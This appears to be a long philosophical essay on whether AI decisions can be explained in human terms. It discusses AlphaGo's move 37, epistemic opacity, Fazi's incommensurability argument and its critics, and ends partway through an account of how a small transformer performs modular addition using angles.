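# Can AI decisions be explained in human terms, or do they follow a logic of their own?

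## The two positions and the opacity they start from

A machine learning system is a computer program that gets its behaviour from data, whereas older programs followed rules that somebody wrote. Such systems score loan applications, sort mail and help to diagnose disease, and often nobody, including their makers, can say in ordinary terms why a given input led to a given output. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether people can have such an explanation and whether they should want one. People in this debate often cite a single move in a board game.

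On 10 March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's company DeepMind, played the second game of a match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles at Go. In Go two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to control more of the board. At move 37 AlphaGo placed a black stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's white stones. Players call this a shoulder hit, and conventional teaching held that a shoulder hit on the fifth line gives the opponent too much ground along the side. DeepMind's head Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators at first took the move for a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win. In its own 2016 account of the match, Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000.

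Later discussion often cites that figure, but it supports less than people tend to claim. It measures how rarely people play a move, and Google gave the same odds, 1 in 10,000, for Lee's own move 78 in the fourth game, the only one he won. Such odds are therefore hardly evidence of a non-human way of thinking. Experts also soon understood move 37. Fan Hui, the European champion, who had been advising the AlphaGo team, remarked that no human would play it, but he needed only about ten seconds to see how the stone worked together with the 18 black stones already on the board. On the same day, the Go programmer Kierulf (2016) connected it, in *AlphaGo Don't Care*, to AlphaGo's moves 15 and 29. Move 15 had looked premature by professional habit, but move 37, a shoulder hit, made the whole group of moves work, and AlphaGo ended up with ten points of territory there. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee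 Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reviewed the game with KataGo, a later program, whose preferred line was to exchange one pair of moves first and then play at the same point.

All of this explains why the move was good. Philosophers would call it a justification, meaning the reasons that make a decision right, as distinct from the causes that produced it. A reader could fully understand Kierulf's account and still know nothing about what happened inside AlphaGo before it played the move. KataGo's agreement confirms the move, but KataGo is also a trained network, and the agreement does not show how either program chose the move.

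The first position is that this gap between how the machine works and how we explain it is permanent, or at least not worth trying to close. Fazi (2021) argues for a version of this in *Beyond Human*. Her main case is AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that saw no human games and learned by playing against itself, starting from random moves. She thinks it won because it played differently from a human, and she describes the "thought" of such machines as "dramatically alien to human thought". She argues that human concepts adequate to these procedures do not currently exist, and that the procedures work without them.

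Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, defend the opposite position, that people subject to automated decisions need explanations they can understand and use. Suppose a bank refuses somebody a loan and says only that the algorithm returned a "no". That is a reason of sorts, like a parent's "because I said so", but the applicant still doesn't know how the algorithm reached its answer or why the answer might be correct. Besold and Uckelman hold that anything able to make deliberate decisions brings with it a need to explain them.

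Put like this, the two positions look like plain contradictories. They are not, because writers on the subject tend to run four separate claims together:

1. The machine's procedure differs from ours.
2. Nobody can state that procedure now.
3. Nobody ever could.
4. Nobody should be asked to.

None of these claims implies the next. A procedure can differ from ours without being obscure. A pocket calculator multiplies in binary by shifting and adding, which is not how anyone multiplies on paper, but any computer engineering textbook explains the method. Before Karl von Frisch decoded the honeybee's dance, nobody could state how bees direct one another to food, but it would have been rash to infer that nobody ever would. Even if no human could ever state a procedure, we might still be right that we ought to demand an account of it, and so keep the machine out of the courtroom or the bank when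 we don't get one. The last claim can also be true when the others are false, since an engineer might be able to explain a spam filter in an afternoon without the explanation being worth the time.

Fazi's own formulation shows how easily three separate claims can be combined. The first is that the machine's thought is alien, which is a claim about difference. The second is that adequate human concepts do not exist "at present", which is a claim about what anyone can state now. The third is that such concepts are unnecessary, which leans towards the view that nobody should be asked for them. Each claim needs its own evidence, so the following sections test them one by one. All three start from the opacity of trained networks. A system is opaque when people can observe its outputs but cannot follow how it reaches them.

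### What a trained network is

AlphaGo and nearly all the systems in this dispute are artificial neural networks. A network of this kind consists of simple units, called neurons by a loose analogy with the brain, and each unit does a small sum. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a number of its own called a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the total through a fixed function. In symbols:

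output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's the weights and b the constant. A common choice for f replaces any negative total with zero and leaves other totals unchanged. A unit with inputs 3 and 2, weights 0.5 and −1, and no constant has a total of 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so it outputs 0. If the second weight were −0.25, the total would be 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, and the unit would output 1. The machine's other operations are no harder to understand than this one.

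Engineers arrange the units in layers. The first layer receives the input (the brightness of each point in a photograph, say), each later layer receives the outputs of the one before it, and the final layer's outputs are the answer. The "deep" in "deep learning" means only that the network has many layers between the first and the last. The numbers that the units output along the way are called activations. The weights stay fixed once training is over, while the activations change with the input.

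The network's weights start out more or less random. A training program then feeds in examples, compares the network's answers with the right ones, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. After many repetitions, the answers are good. The programmers specified the arrangement of units and the rule for shifting weights, but training produced the weights themselves, and with them whatever method the network now has for telling one kind of dog from another.

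Some patterns of activation come to track features of the input. In the Nautilus article *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?*, the neuroscientist Aaron Bornstein describes how the computer scientist Jason Yosinski sat in front of a webcam connected to a deep network and found one unit whose activation rose when a face came into view. A representation is a pattern of activations that reliably tracks some feature and that later layers use. The second condition matters because a unit could respond whenever a face appears and still have no influence on the answer. An observer could then learn something about the picture from that unit, but nothing about the decision.

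In one sense, then, people know everything about such a network, because they can print out every weight and repeat every sum. The example in Nautilus is AlexNet, a network that labels photographs and has over 60 million weights. Yosinski said that anyone claiming some understanding of it would need some understanding of those 60 million numbers. Their quantity is one difficulty. Another is that a single weight only fixes how strongly one unit's output counts in another unit's sum. What that output stands for, if anything, depends on all the weights below it, and its effect depends on all the weights above, so reading the weights one by one reveals neither.

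The same thing happens with systems nobody would call intelligent. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, the philosopher of science Humphreys (2009) quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagines a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water. The computer would produce a mountain of tape with nothing on it labelled turbulence or temperature. To find these properties in the record, one must already have the idea of them and know what to compute.

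### Three kinds of opacity

People also call systems opaque for unrelated reasons. Fazi adopts a distinction that the information scholar Jenna Burrell drew in 2016 between three kinds of opacity. The first is secrecy, where a company or state hides its algorithm to protect a trade secret or an advantage. The second is lack of technical skill, since most people are not trained to read and write code. The third comes from a mismatch between how machine learning works and how people reason. Training adjusts a huge number of quantities at once to reduce one measure of error ("high-dimensional optimisation"), and nothing in that process favours quantities that correspond to things people have words for. People reason step by step, with a handful of considerations at a time, each of which means something to them.

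A Nautilus story about the IBM researcher Dmitry Malioutov involves more than one of these kinds of opacity. He had built a neural network for a large insurance company and could not explain it to the client. The opacity came partly from lack of skill, because the client's staff had no training in machine learning. But the mismatch was also present, since training might not have helped them. Even experts with full access to such a network are not much better able to understand it.

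The two positions disagree only about the mismatch. Disclosure can remedy secrecy, and education or a competent expert witness can remedy lack of skill. Either remedy may be politically hard to obtain, but no one believes that a trade secret shows a logic beyond human reach. The alien-logic position can only be right about the opacity that remains when the company has published every weight and the person reading them is the engineer who trained the network.

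### The argument from scale

The simplest reason to think the mismatch is beyond repair is the size of the models. A modern language model produces text in word-pieces, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. In a dense network, which uses all its weights for every word-piece, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a network with 100 billion weights does about 200 billion operations per word-piece. A person who did one operation a second, without sleep, would need about 6,300 years to work through a single word-piece and over three million years to work through a reply of 500. Many current models use only part of their weights at each step, but a network that used a tenth of the 100 billion would still take about 630 years per word-piece.

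The calculation shows that no person can survey all the steps. The argument from scale also assumes that understanding requires surveying them all, which the calculation does not establish. Eight billion people working at the same rate could share out the 200 billion operations and finish in 25 seconds, if we ignore the fact that some operations must wait for others, but no one would understand the computation any better than before.

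Humphreys wrote the standard definition of epistemic opacity for computer simulations, before deep learning became prominent, but it applies to deep learning too. A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t when X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". It is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X when X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of them. If X ranges over all human beings, the weaker notion corresponds to the claim that nobody can state the procedure now, and the stronger one to the claim that nobody ever could.

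The 6,300 years a person would need to work through a large network's 200 billion operations make the network opaque by the stronger standard only if each operation is an epistemically relevant element. Humphreys leaves that open. He notes that what counts as relevant depends on the kind of process, and that even in a mathematical proof one reader may need a step that another finds too trivial to mention. He also makes a concession about simulations that exist only because nobody can solve their equations on paper. If mathematicians found the solutions, he writes, the opacity of the relation between the model and its application would disappear. The machine would still perform the same billions of steps, but a person would no longer need them. So a process that looks essentially opaque may simply be one that we lack a shorter way to understand. The philosopher San Pedro's *Degrees of Epistemic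 Opacity* goes further and treats opacity as a matter of degree, which seems to better describe a network that researchers have understood only in part.

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that for certain decisions no explanation can be both fully accurate and comprehensible. An explanation that reports everything that contributed to a network's decision is just a copy of the network, which no human can understand, while an explanation simple enough to understand is no longer accurate. His example is a network that approves or refuses mortgages based on a hundred facts about the applicant. Listing all hundred with their weights would be useless. Naming the one or two that mattered most would be readable, but the others also contributed, and a decision based on the top one or two alone might have come out differently.

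He supports this with a mathematical argument. A useful explanation has to be shorter than the whole model but keep everything relevant to the decision, and he treats this as a problem of lossless compression, which allows the original to be restored exactly. Not everything can be compressed this way. There are eight strings of three binary digits and only seven shorter ones (counting the empty string), so no scheme can give each of the eight its own shorter code. The same holds at every length, and fewer than one string in 500 can be shortened by ten digits or more.

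The mathematics is correct, but it concerns strings in general, and a trained network is not a random string. It does well on examples it has never seen because training fitted it to regularities in the data, and regularity makes compression possible. Compression alone does not help much, since a network of 100 billion weights that shrank by a factor of ten would still contain ten billion numbers. The counting argument shows that *some* possible decisions have no shorter exact description, but not that any given mortgage refusal is one of them. Yampolskiy himself allows that narrow systems in restricted domains, such as a program for tic-tac-toe, are fully explainable.

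Yampolskiy also uses two different standards for an explanation. In the mortgage case, it has to include all the causes of the decision. Later he describes the ideal explanation as a proof that the decision is correct, and imagines a chess program that explains sacrificing its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves. A strong player could follow that proof, and it would include everything relevant to whether the sacrifice was right, though not how the program found it. So by the second standard an explanation can be both exact and comprehensible, and the dilemma arises only if an explanation has to give the causes.

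### What an explanation may leave out

Even for causes, the obvious reply is that every explanation of a complex system leaves things out. A cook who says that the water boiled because it reached 100 degrees has left out the movements of some 10²⁵ molecules, but nobody would call the explanation inaccurate. Besold and Uckelman's account of explanation allows for such omissions. They argue that a reason counts as a practical explanation if it bears on the purpose of the question and helps the hearer act in a more informed way, and that it need only approximate the truth. For example, the right answer to why a car is red depends on who is asking. In a physics lesson, it may be the wavelengths that the paint reflects. For a police officer looking for a blue car, it may be that somebody painted it, and for someone who knows that the owner dislikes red, it may be that the dealer had no other colour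 left.

Their tolerance for approximation concedes more than is needed to answer Yampolskiy, who said all along that readable explanations are inexact. An explanation can leave facts out without getting anything wrong. Suppose, for simplicity, that the mortgage system adds up points and refuses anyone with a total below zero. An applicant's debts and missed payments together contribute −60. If the other 98 facts could never add more than 45 between them, then "you were refused because of your debts and missed payments" is incomplete but true, because the applicant would have been refused whatever the rest of the file contained. If the other 98 could have added 80, the same sentence is misleading, since a different file with the same debts and missed payments might have got through. In a real network the contributions interact instead of simply adding up, so it is harder to check whether an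 incomplete explanation is misleading, but it can still be checked. The number of omitted facts does not by itself determine the answer.

The neuroscientist David Marr, in his book *Vision* (1982), distinguished three levels at which one can understand any machine that processes information, and one could look for a short account of a network at any of them. The goal is what the machine computes and why. The algorithm is how it represents its inputs and outputs and the steps it takes to get from one to the other. The implementation is the physical parts that carry out those steps. In Marr's example of a cash register, the goal is addition, because that is the right way to combine prices. The algorithm might be the one taught in school, which adds the digits from the right and carries. The implementation might be gears or transistors. Someone who knows the goal and the algorithm understands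 the cash register fairly well, even if they can't name any of its parts.

The 6,300 years are the time it takes to follow the lowest level, the implementation (or, strictly, the arithmetic that the chips implement). A person who wanted to know how the network does what it does would not start there. AlphaGo's higher levels are partly understood because people designed them. Hassabis describes the procedure in a few lines: the program learned from human games which moves are plausible, improved by playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself, and in play looked ahead only along the most promising lines before it picked the move most likely to win. That account of the algorithm is true, but it does not explain how the trained networks judge moves. To learn why they rated a shoulder hit on the fifth line worth considering, when the human games they first learned from made it so unlikely,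 we would have to understand the algorithm inside the networks, which nobody designed.

The missing middle level is sometimes very simple. Nautilus reports an experiment in which researchers at Virginia Tech asked a network questions about photographs and recorded which parts of each picture it examined. When they asked whether there were drapes on the window, the network searched the bottom of the picture instead of looking for a window, and it stopped if it found a bed, apparently because the windows with drapes in its training data were mostly in bedrooms. A one-sentence description of this shortcut covers a good part of what the network was doing, and it is more useful than the network's weights would be because it also indicates where the network will fail. It shows, too, that a network trained to recognize drapes had partly learned to recognize bedrooms.

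Other cases are harder to explain. In 1996 Adrian Thompson of Sussex University used an automated process of trial and selection to design a circuit that could tell two audio tones apart. The circuit worked almost perfectly, but it needed some components that were not connected to the rest. Thompson had the complete layout but could not explain the circuit from it. He had to experiment on the circuit to find that the stray components affected the others through small fluctuations in the electrical field. This account is also short, but it is at the level of implementation, which someone using Marr's scheme to find a quick answer would have skipped. Marr's levels suggest where to look for an explanation, but they do not guarantee that one will be found at any given level.

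A short account that fits is not always a good one. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin told Nautilus, in connection with Yosinski's face unit, that a complex model allows many explanations and a researcher may just pick the one they want to be correct. Yosinski had a partial answer. He had a program adjust an image until it excited a chosen unit as much as possible, and for some units the result was a ghostly but recognisable picture of the thing the unit was thought to detect. However, the program was constrained to keep the image close to the structure of natural photographs. Without that constraint, it produced images that the network labelled with complete confidence but that looked like static to people. The short account "this unit detects faces" is accurate enough in front of a webcam, but it may be wrong about what the unit responds to in general.

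So the reply shows that size alone doesn't put a network beyond explanation, but it doesn't settle the harder part of the dispute. The cook's explanation works because water has a temperature. Humphreys points out that physics already had such higher-level notions for water, whereas some simulations produce large-scale patterns that need new descriptions before anyone can discuss them. A trained network might have no higher-level patterns between its goal and its arithmetic, only a vast number of small adjustments that happen to add up to the right answer. Or it might be full of regularities that no human concept fits, which is what Fazi means by calling human and machine abstraction incommensurable. A counting argument about how few properties have any description at all might lead one to expect such regularities. Researchers have to check each behaviour of each network separately to find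 out whether a good short account of it exists.

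## The argument that machine abstraction cannot be translated

In April 2017 the writer David Weinberger presented the alien-logic position to a wide audience. His blog post *Alien knowledge* (2017) announced a long essay about machine learning systems that are sometimes more accurate than people by "thinking" in ways people can't follow. Clark (2017), in *Our Machines Now Have Knowledge We’ll Never Understand*, quotes the essay's central claim that computer-based justification is "not at all like human justification. It is alien." Weinberger added that alien doesn't mean wrong, and that machines may come closer to the truth about the world than people ever could.

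Weinberger's argument uses "justification" for both our reason to trust a network's output and the procedure that produced it. Since Plato, philosophers have commonly held that a true belief counts as knowledge only if the believer has good grounds for it. Weinberger argues that when we believe something because of a network's output, our grounds lie in a model that no human mind can take in. But the reason to trust AlphaGo's moves, as he points out himself, is that it wins games, and that is a familiar kind of reason. Only the network's procedure is too complex for anyone to take in. He also remarks that someone who memorised all of AlphaGo's weights would learn nothing about how it plays, just as a diagram of a human player's neural states would not reveal how she came to her move. If so, failing to find reasons in the weights is not evidence of an alien mind, because we would also fail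 to find them in a human brain.

Weinberger's essay shows at most that people can't follow these procedures. Showing that nobody could put them into human terms requires a further argument, which Fazi offers.

### Fazi's premises

She does not number her steps, but they run roughly as follows:

1. A deep network forms its own abstractions from data. Its programmers do not supply them.
2. To share an abstraction, the one who communicates it and the one who receives it need some common experience.
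3. People and machines have no common experience.
4. Therefore no common standard exists by which to compare human and machine abstractions. They are incommensurable.
5. Therefore people who try to translate a network's abstractions into human terms may find that there is nothing to translate.

Fazi's main illustration of a network forming its own abstractions is a handwritten zero. Programmers found it very hard to write explicit rules for reading handwriting, because people recognise shapes at a glance and can't easily turn that ability into instructions. With deep learning, they give the network thousands of scans of zeros. A person might describe a zero as a vertical oval, but the network receives each scan as a grid of numbers and learns to detect complex patterns of darker and lighter pixels. Fazi holds that no person would or could have formed the resulting representations. She adds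 that AlphaGo Zero is doubly autonomous, because it took neither its moves nor its training games from people. She therefore thinks DeepMind's word "superhuman" is misleading and prefers "non-human" or "inhuman".

The zero shows that networks form abstractions nobody gave them, but not that people could not have formed the same ones. Suppose a single unit reads a three-by-three image in which 1 means dark and 0 means light. The unit has a weight of 1 for each of the eight outer pixels, a weight of −8 for the middle pixel and a constant of −4. A tiny zero, with its outer pixels dark and its middle light, produces a total of 8 − 4 = 4. A solid dark square produces 8 − 8 − 4 = −4, and a vertical stroke down the middle column produces 2 − 8 − 4 = −10. If the unit replaces negative totals with zero, it responds to only the first of these three images. Although the unit processes only numbers in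 a grid, "a mostly dark ring around a light middle" is a good description of what it detects, and is not far from the human's oval.

A real digit-reading network has many more units, and some of them may have no such neat description. But we can't infer that from the fact that the network works on matrices of pixel values, because every such network does, including those whose features are easy to name. Anyone who makes that inference is confusing the form of a network's input with the distinctions the network draws in it.

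AlphaGo Zero is a better example for her argument, because it learned without human games. Yet she acknowledges in a note that its neural network computes two functions inside a larger program whose overall strategy is known. One function identifies promising moves, and the other estimates who is winning. So anything alien would lie in how the network computes these two functions.

Fazi offers hardly any argument for the premise that sharing an abstraction requires common experience. She states it in a sentence and adds that people and computational agents "of course" do not meet the condition. Her case for it rests mostly on incommensurability, an idea she borrows from the philosophy of science.

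### Translating and interpreting

The word "incommensurable" comes from Greek mathematics. Two lengths are incommensurable if no unit, however small, fits a whole number of times into both. The side and diagonal of a square are an example. If some unit fit *q* times into the side and *p* times into the diagonal, then by Pythagoras's theorem *p*² would equal 2*q*². But the factor 2 occurs an even number of times in any square number, and therefore an odd number of times in twice a square number, so no whole numbers satisfy the equation. One can still compare the two lengths. The diagonal is between 1.41 and 1.42 times as long as the side, and one can narrow that range as far as one likes.

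In 1962 Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, working independently, applied the word "incommensurable" to scientific theories. They argued that successive theories may lack a common vocabulary, and that no neutral language exists in which to state both and choose between them. For Kuhn, the differences also extended to methods, to how scientists classify things and to what they perceive. Critics accused both men of making science irrational. Both replied that scientists can compare theories, but less easily than earlier philosophers had assumed.

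Fazi reports a distinction Kuhn later drew between translating a term and interpreting it, which is important to her argument. Translating a term means replacing it with an equivalent in another language, while interpreting it means making it intelligible. When languages are incommensurable, some terms have no equivalent and so cannot be translated, but a person may still learn to interpret them.

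Phlogiston, one of the cases Kuhn discussed, shows that a term can be interpreted without being translated. Many eighteenth-century chemists held that a burning substance gives off phlogiston, and that a candle under a glass jar goes out once the air can absorb no more of it. Modern chemistry has no word that could replace "phlogiston" throughout an old text, because burning substances combine with oxygen and release nothing that fits the description of phlogiston. A student can still learn what those chemists meant by working through their experiments and learning the connected terms together, until she can say what they would have predicted in a new case.

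People could treat a machine concept in the same way. Suppose a Go program groups certain positions together and players have no word for the group, so there is nothing to translate the concept into. Players could still study examples, guess what the positions have in common and test themselves on new ones until they sorted them as the program does. They could then coin a word. Researchers have tried something like this with chess grandmasters. *Chasm of comprehension*, a blog post, quotes press reports on 55 games that a version of AlphaGo played against itself and that DeepMind released for players to study. The experts who studied them kept using the word "alien" but also understood parts of them. The Chinese professional Shi Yue said they were how he imagined games from far in the future, which suggests their play was ahead of human Go rather than unconnected to it.

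Fazi uses Kuhn's distinction between interpretation and translation to criticise the explanation programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA wanted to pair more interpretable models with interfaces that would give users explanations in their own terms, and Fazi thinks it wrongly assumed that interpreting a system means translating it. The criticism may be fair, but it weakens her conclusion. If interpretation doesn't require translation, people may still be able to explain an abstraction that they can't translate. Yet her article ends by suggesting that there may be nothing to translate because "the possibility of human representation never existed in the first place". That would rule out interpretation as well, and nothing in Kuhn supports it.

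She presents that last thought only as a risk, and leaves the question to future research. She also writes that programmers do "not yet" fully understand what their networks have learned. Like the "at present" in her main claim, this describes the state of research in about 2020, when the article appeared, and doesn't support the claim that machine abstraction can never be translated.

She also says that Kuhn's and Feyerabend's notion of incommensurability is not enough for her purpose and that she wants a more radical one. Chemists who believed in phlogiston and chemists who believed in oxygen disagreed about burning, but they had all seen a flame and felt its heat. Students can reconstruct the older theory partly because they have too. If people and machines share no such experience, interpretation may fail along with translation. Her argument therefore depends on its premises about common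 experience, which Kuhn's work doesn't establish.

### Davidson's objection and Fazi's reply

The American philosopher Donald Davidson thought that the idea of an untranslatable way of thinking makes no sense. In a lecture published in 1974, he criticised the notion of a conceptual scheme, a system of concepts that one group of people uses to organise its experience and that another group might not share. He proposed identifying schemes with languages, so that two groups have different schemes only if translation between their languages fails.

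Davidson first considers total failure of translation. Before we could say that a creature's noises express a scheme we can't translate, we would need grounds for calling the noises a language, and he finds none that don't depend on our being able to translate at least some of them. He then considers partial failure. If a stranger's sentence sounds false to us, she may have an odd belief or be using a word in an unfamiliar sense. To decide which, we have to assume that we agree with her about most other things. So we can recognise a local breakdown in translation only if translation succeeds nearly everywhere else.

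In 2025 the media theorist Denson, in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, turned this argument against Fazi. He was responding to her 2024 article on large language models, not the one about handwritten zeros. She argues there that a language model has no access to the things words refer to and builds a self-contained world out of relations between words. It can connect the English "sea" with the Italian "mare", for example, but not with childhood summers by the Mediterranean. Denson replies that a model trained on enough poetry and memoirs from that coast might make the association about as well as most speakers of English or Italian. He also points out that we recognise a model's "hallucinations", its plausible but invented statements, as mistakes only because we take the rest of its output to be about the world we live in. He traces this connection to the training text,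 since people who shared our form of life wrote it. Their individual beliefs don't survive the processing intact, but they shape the output as a whole.

This is a good argument about a model's output, because that output is in English. It doesn't apply to the representations inside the network, and Denson more or less says so. He argues that there is no translation between a model's internal vectors (the lists of numbers it computes with) and our words, but that this is not a *failure* of translation, because the computer is not using a language at that level, any more than a brain is at the level of its electrochemistry.

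If this is right, Davidson's argument cannot refute the claim that machine abstractions are alien, since it concerns languages. But this also weakens the comparison with Kuhn, because his incommensurability holds between languages, or between theories stated in them, and a layer of activations is neither. To explain the layer, researchers need to find out what the activations respond to and what effect they have, much as a physiologist does with a nerve cell. They may not succeed, but they don't need an English sentence that means the same as the layer.

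In the same year, Fazi replied in *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models* that Davidson had misdescribed the people he criticised. Kuhn came to regard incommensurability as local, affecting particular groups of related terms rather than whole languages. Feyerabend thought that people can overcome difficulties of translation through practice and immersion. Fazi added that she had called comparison between human and machine thought difficult and necessary, but never impossible.

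This seems correct as a defence of Kuhn and Feyerabend, but it weakens her own claim. If incommensurability is local, a network might have some concepts we can translate and others we can't, and we would have to find out which. If practice and immersion can overcome it, the lack of a translation today is weak evidence about what patient researchers might learn. With this reply she keeps a modest version of her claim but gives up the "never" of her earlier article.

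Fazi replies that hallucinations are errors only for human readers. A language model produces a probable continuation of the text whether or not the result is true, so an invented court case and a real one come out of the same kind of process. She says people and machines exchange text, but not necessarily its meaning. Denson counts one world, but she therefore counts three: the machine's, ours, and one that we might build together. She may well be right that a model's procedure involves no attempt to refer to anything. But she has described this difference from our own procedure in ordinary English, so her account of why models hallucinate is itself a partial explanation of what they do.

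What she keeps throughout is the claim that people and machines share no experience. Untranslatability as such, she now says, is not the crux.

### Whether understanding needs common experience

In *Making AI Intelligible*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a woman called Lucie whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network, SmartCredit, has given her a credit score of 550. The bank offers to show her the network, which has ten layers of 128 neurons each and about 150,000 weighted connections. Lucie points to a neuron in the middle whose output begins with the number 13,483 and asks what that number indicates about her. The bank tells her that the number doesn't mean anything in particular, and that only the network as a whole assesses her credit.

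Cappelen and Dever think the bank has looked for meaning in the wrong place. A human brain is also a mass of neurons passing signals, and nobody has learned what "it's raining" means by inspecting one. Theories of human meaning instead appeal to factors such as what causes people to use a word or the community in which they use it. Philosophers call these theories externalist because they hold that facts outside the speaker's head help determine what the speaker means. Cappelen and Dever propose extending externalism to AI systems, after revising the parts that fit only humans.

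On this approach, Lucie's score is about credit because of its history and its use. Programmers trained SmartCredit on millions of old cases, each scored by a human assessor, and kept adjusting the weights until the outputs came close to those scores. The bank then adopted the output as a credit score and acts on it. With other training data, the same program could have learned to predict people's favourite films. A person can establish both the history and the use of the score without sharing any experience with SmartCredit.

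Cappelen and Dever describe AI systems as aliens already among us, much stranger than the aliens of philosophy and science fiction, which tend to have beliefs and desires like ours. They also note that Davidson's reasoning would deny that anything too unlike us has a language. They still hope to find content in these systems, so it is at least possible to accept that machines differ radically from people without concluding that nobody can interpret them.

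Their approach has a limit, though. Lucie also wants to know why she got 550, whether it was her income, the late card payments in her early twenties, or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter. Cappelen and Dever agree that a good theory should cover such inner reasons as well as the output. But the programmers compared only the final score with a human's judgement. Nobody trained the neuron that produced 13,483 to stand for anything, and the bank makes no use of it. If it has a meaning, the evidence must come from what makes its output rise or fall and from what the later layers do with it. Under externalism, such facts can give the neuron a meaning, but somebody still has to examine the network to find them.

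*The Nooscope Manifested* (Pasquinelli and Joler, 2021) rejects the idea that AI is an alien mind, or an "intelligent machine" at all, and treats it as a tool for producing knowledge. It describes machine learning as "an instrument of knowledge magnification" that reveals patterns in data too vast for people to survey, and compares it to the optical instruments of astronomy and medicine. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what experience we share with a network, because a network is an instrument.

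One objection to the telescope analogy is that people understand telescopes because they designed them, whereas nobody designed the abstractions inside a trained network. The difference is real, but people can learn to read an instrument before they have a theory of how it works, by comparing its output with things they know by other means. Galileo was using his telescope before anyone had a satisfactory theory of how it formed images. In Venice in 1609 he showed officials ships that were still too far out to see with the naked eye, and they could check the instrument by waiting for the ships to come in. The analogy shows that people can interpret a device with which they share no experience, though it does not prove that they will find a theory of every network.

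Animals are perhaps a fairer test, since they do have procedures that nobody designed. Around 1940 the zoologist Donald Griffin and his colleagues recorded the cries of flying bats, which are too high for humans to hear, and found that bats with covered ears or mouths blundered into wires. The bats were finding their way by echo, which is easy to explain. Sound travels at about 340 metres a second, so an echo that returns after a hundredth of a second has covered 3.4 metres, and the object is 1.7 metres away. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in 1974 that people cannot know what it is like to be a bat. He may be right, but Griffin didn't need to know that to find out how a bat avoids a wire. He could change what the bat heard and watch what it did.

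The argument appears to work only if "experience" changes its meaning between the premise that understanding requires common experience and the premise that people and machines have none. If the word means feeling, sensing and living a life, people and machines do seem to have none in common, since even someone who thinks that networks might have experiences would hardly expect them to resemble ours. But understanding doesn't require common experience of that kind, because people have understood bats and telescopes without it. If "experience" means only dealing with some of the same things, it is more plausible that understanding requires it, but then the second premise is false. The network that learned to recognise zeros learned from scans of human handwriting in which people had marked the zeros. Language models learn from text that people wrote. AlphaGo Zero saw no human games, but it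 played on the same board as Lee Sedol, by the same rules, and counted the same positions as wins.

Fazi's premise that deep networks form their own abstractions still holds, and it is important. Those abstractions may not match the categories people already have, and some may be very hard to learn even for someone who can run any test on the network. A 2026 proposal calls representations with no adequate human counterpart "xeno-representations". But the lack of a shared life between people and machines is not evidence that a network contains such representations.

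## Unfamiliar procedures that have been explained: how networks add

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain the procedures networks use, including ones that no person would use. They look for the causal steps inside a network that produce its behaviour, then test their explanation by altering those steps and checking how the output changes, much as Griffin covered his bats' ears. Some of their most complete results concern addition. Everybody knows how to add, so researchers can easily see when a network does it in a way that nobody would, and they always know the right answer.

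The best-studied task is modular addition, which is how people add hours on a clock. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1, because the count starts again after 12. Mathematicians call 12 the modulus and write 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12). With a modulus of 113, a person adding 70 and 80 would get 150, subtract 113 and answer 37.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add with a modulus of 113. Transformers, the design behind most language models, have layers called attention that carry information from one position in the input to another. The input was two numbers and an equals sign. The network gave each of the 113 possible answers a score, and the one with the highest score counted as its answer. Each number was an arbitrary symbol to the network, with nothing to indicate that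 71 comes after 70. The researchers trained their main network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it learned to add nearly all the others correctly too, so it must have found some general method.

### Addition by angles

Nanda and colleagues worked out the method from the network's weights and activations. The network treats each number as an angle, adds the two angles, and scores each candidate answer by how close its angle is to the sum.

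This is easiest to follow on a 12-hour clock. Neighbouring hours are 30° apart, so 9 is at 270° and 7 is at 210°, and the two angles add up to 480°. A full turn is 360°, so 480° points in the same direction as 120°, which is 4 o'clock. A person who adds 9 and 7 to get 16 has to subtract 12 to reach 4, but adding angles makes that step unnecessary because directions repeat after every full turn.

The score of a candidate answer c is

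score(c) = cos(w(a + b − c))

where a and b are the two inputs and w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, here 30°. The cosine of an angle is 1 at 0°, falls to 0 at 90° and reaches −1 at 180°. The right answer, 4, lies exactly at 120° and scores 1. The next hour, 5, is 30° away and scores 0.87, while 10 is on the opposite side of the clock and scores −1.

The network can't add angles directly, because it stores each number as the two coordinates of a point on the circle, the cosine and the sine of its angle. Adding the coordinates of two points doesn't produce the point at the combined angle. School trigonometry has two identities that do:

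cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 9, the cosine is 0 and the sine is −1. For 7, they are −0.87 and −0.5. The first identity gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × (−0.5) = −0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 120°. A third identity of the same kind combines them with the cosine and sine for each candidate answer to produce that answer's score. People don't add this way, but anyone who remembers some trigonometry can check the steps.

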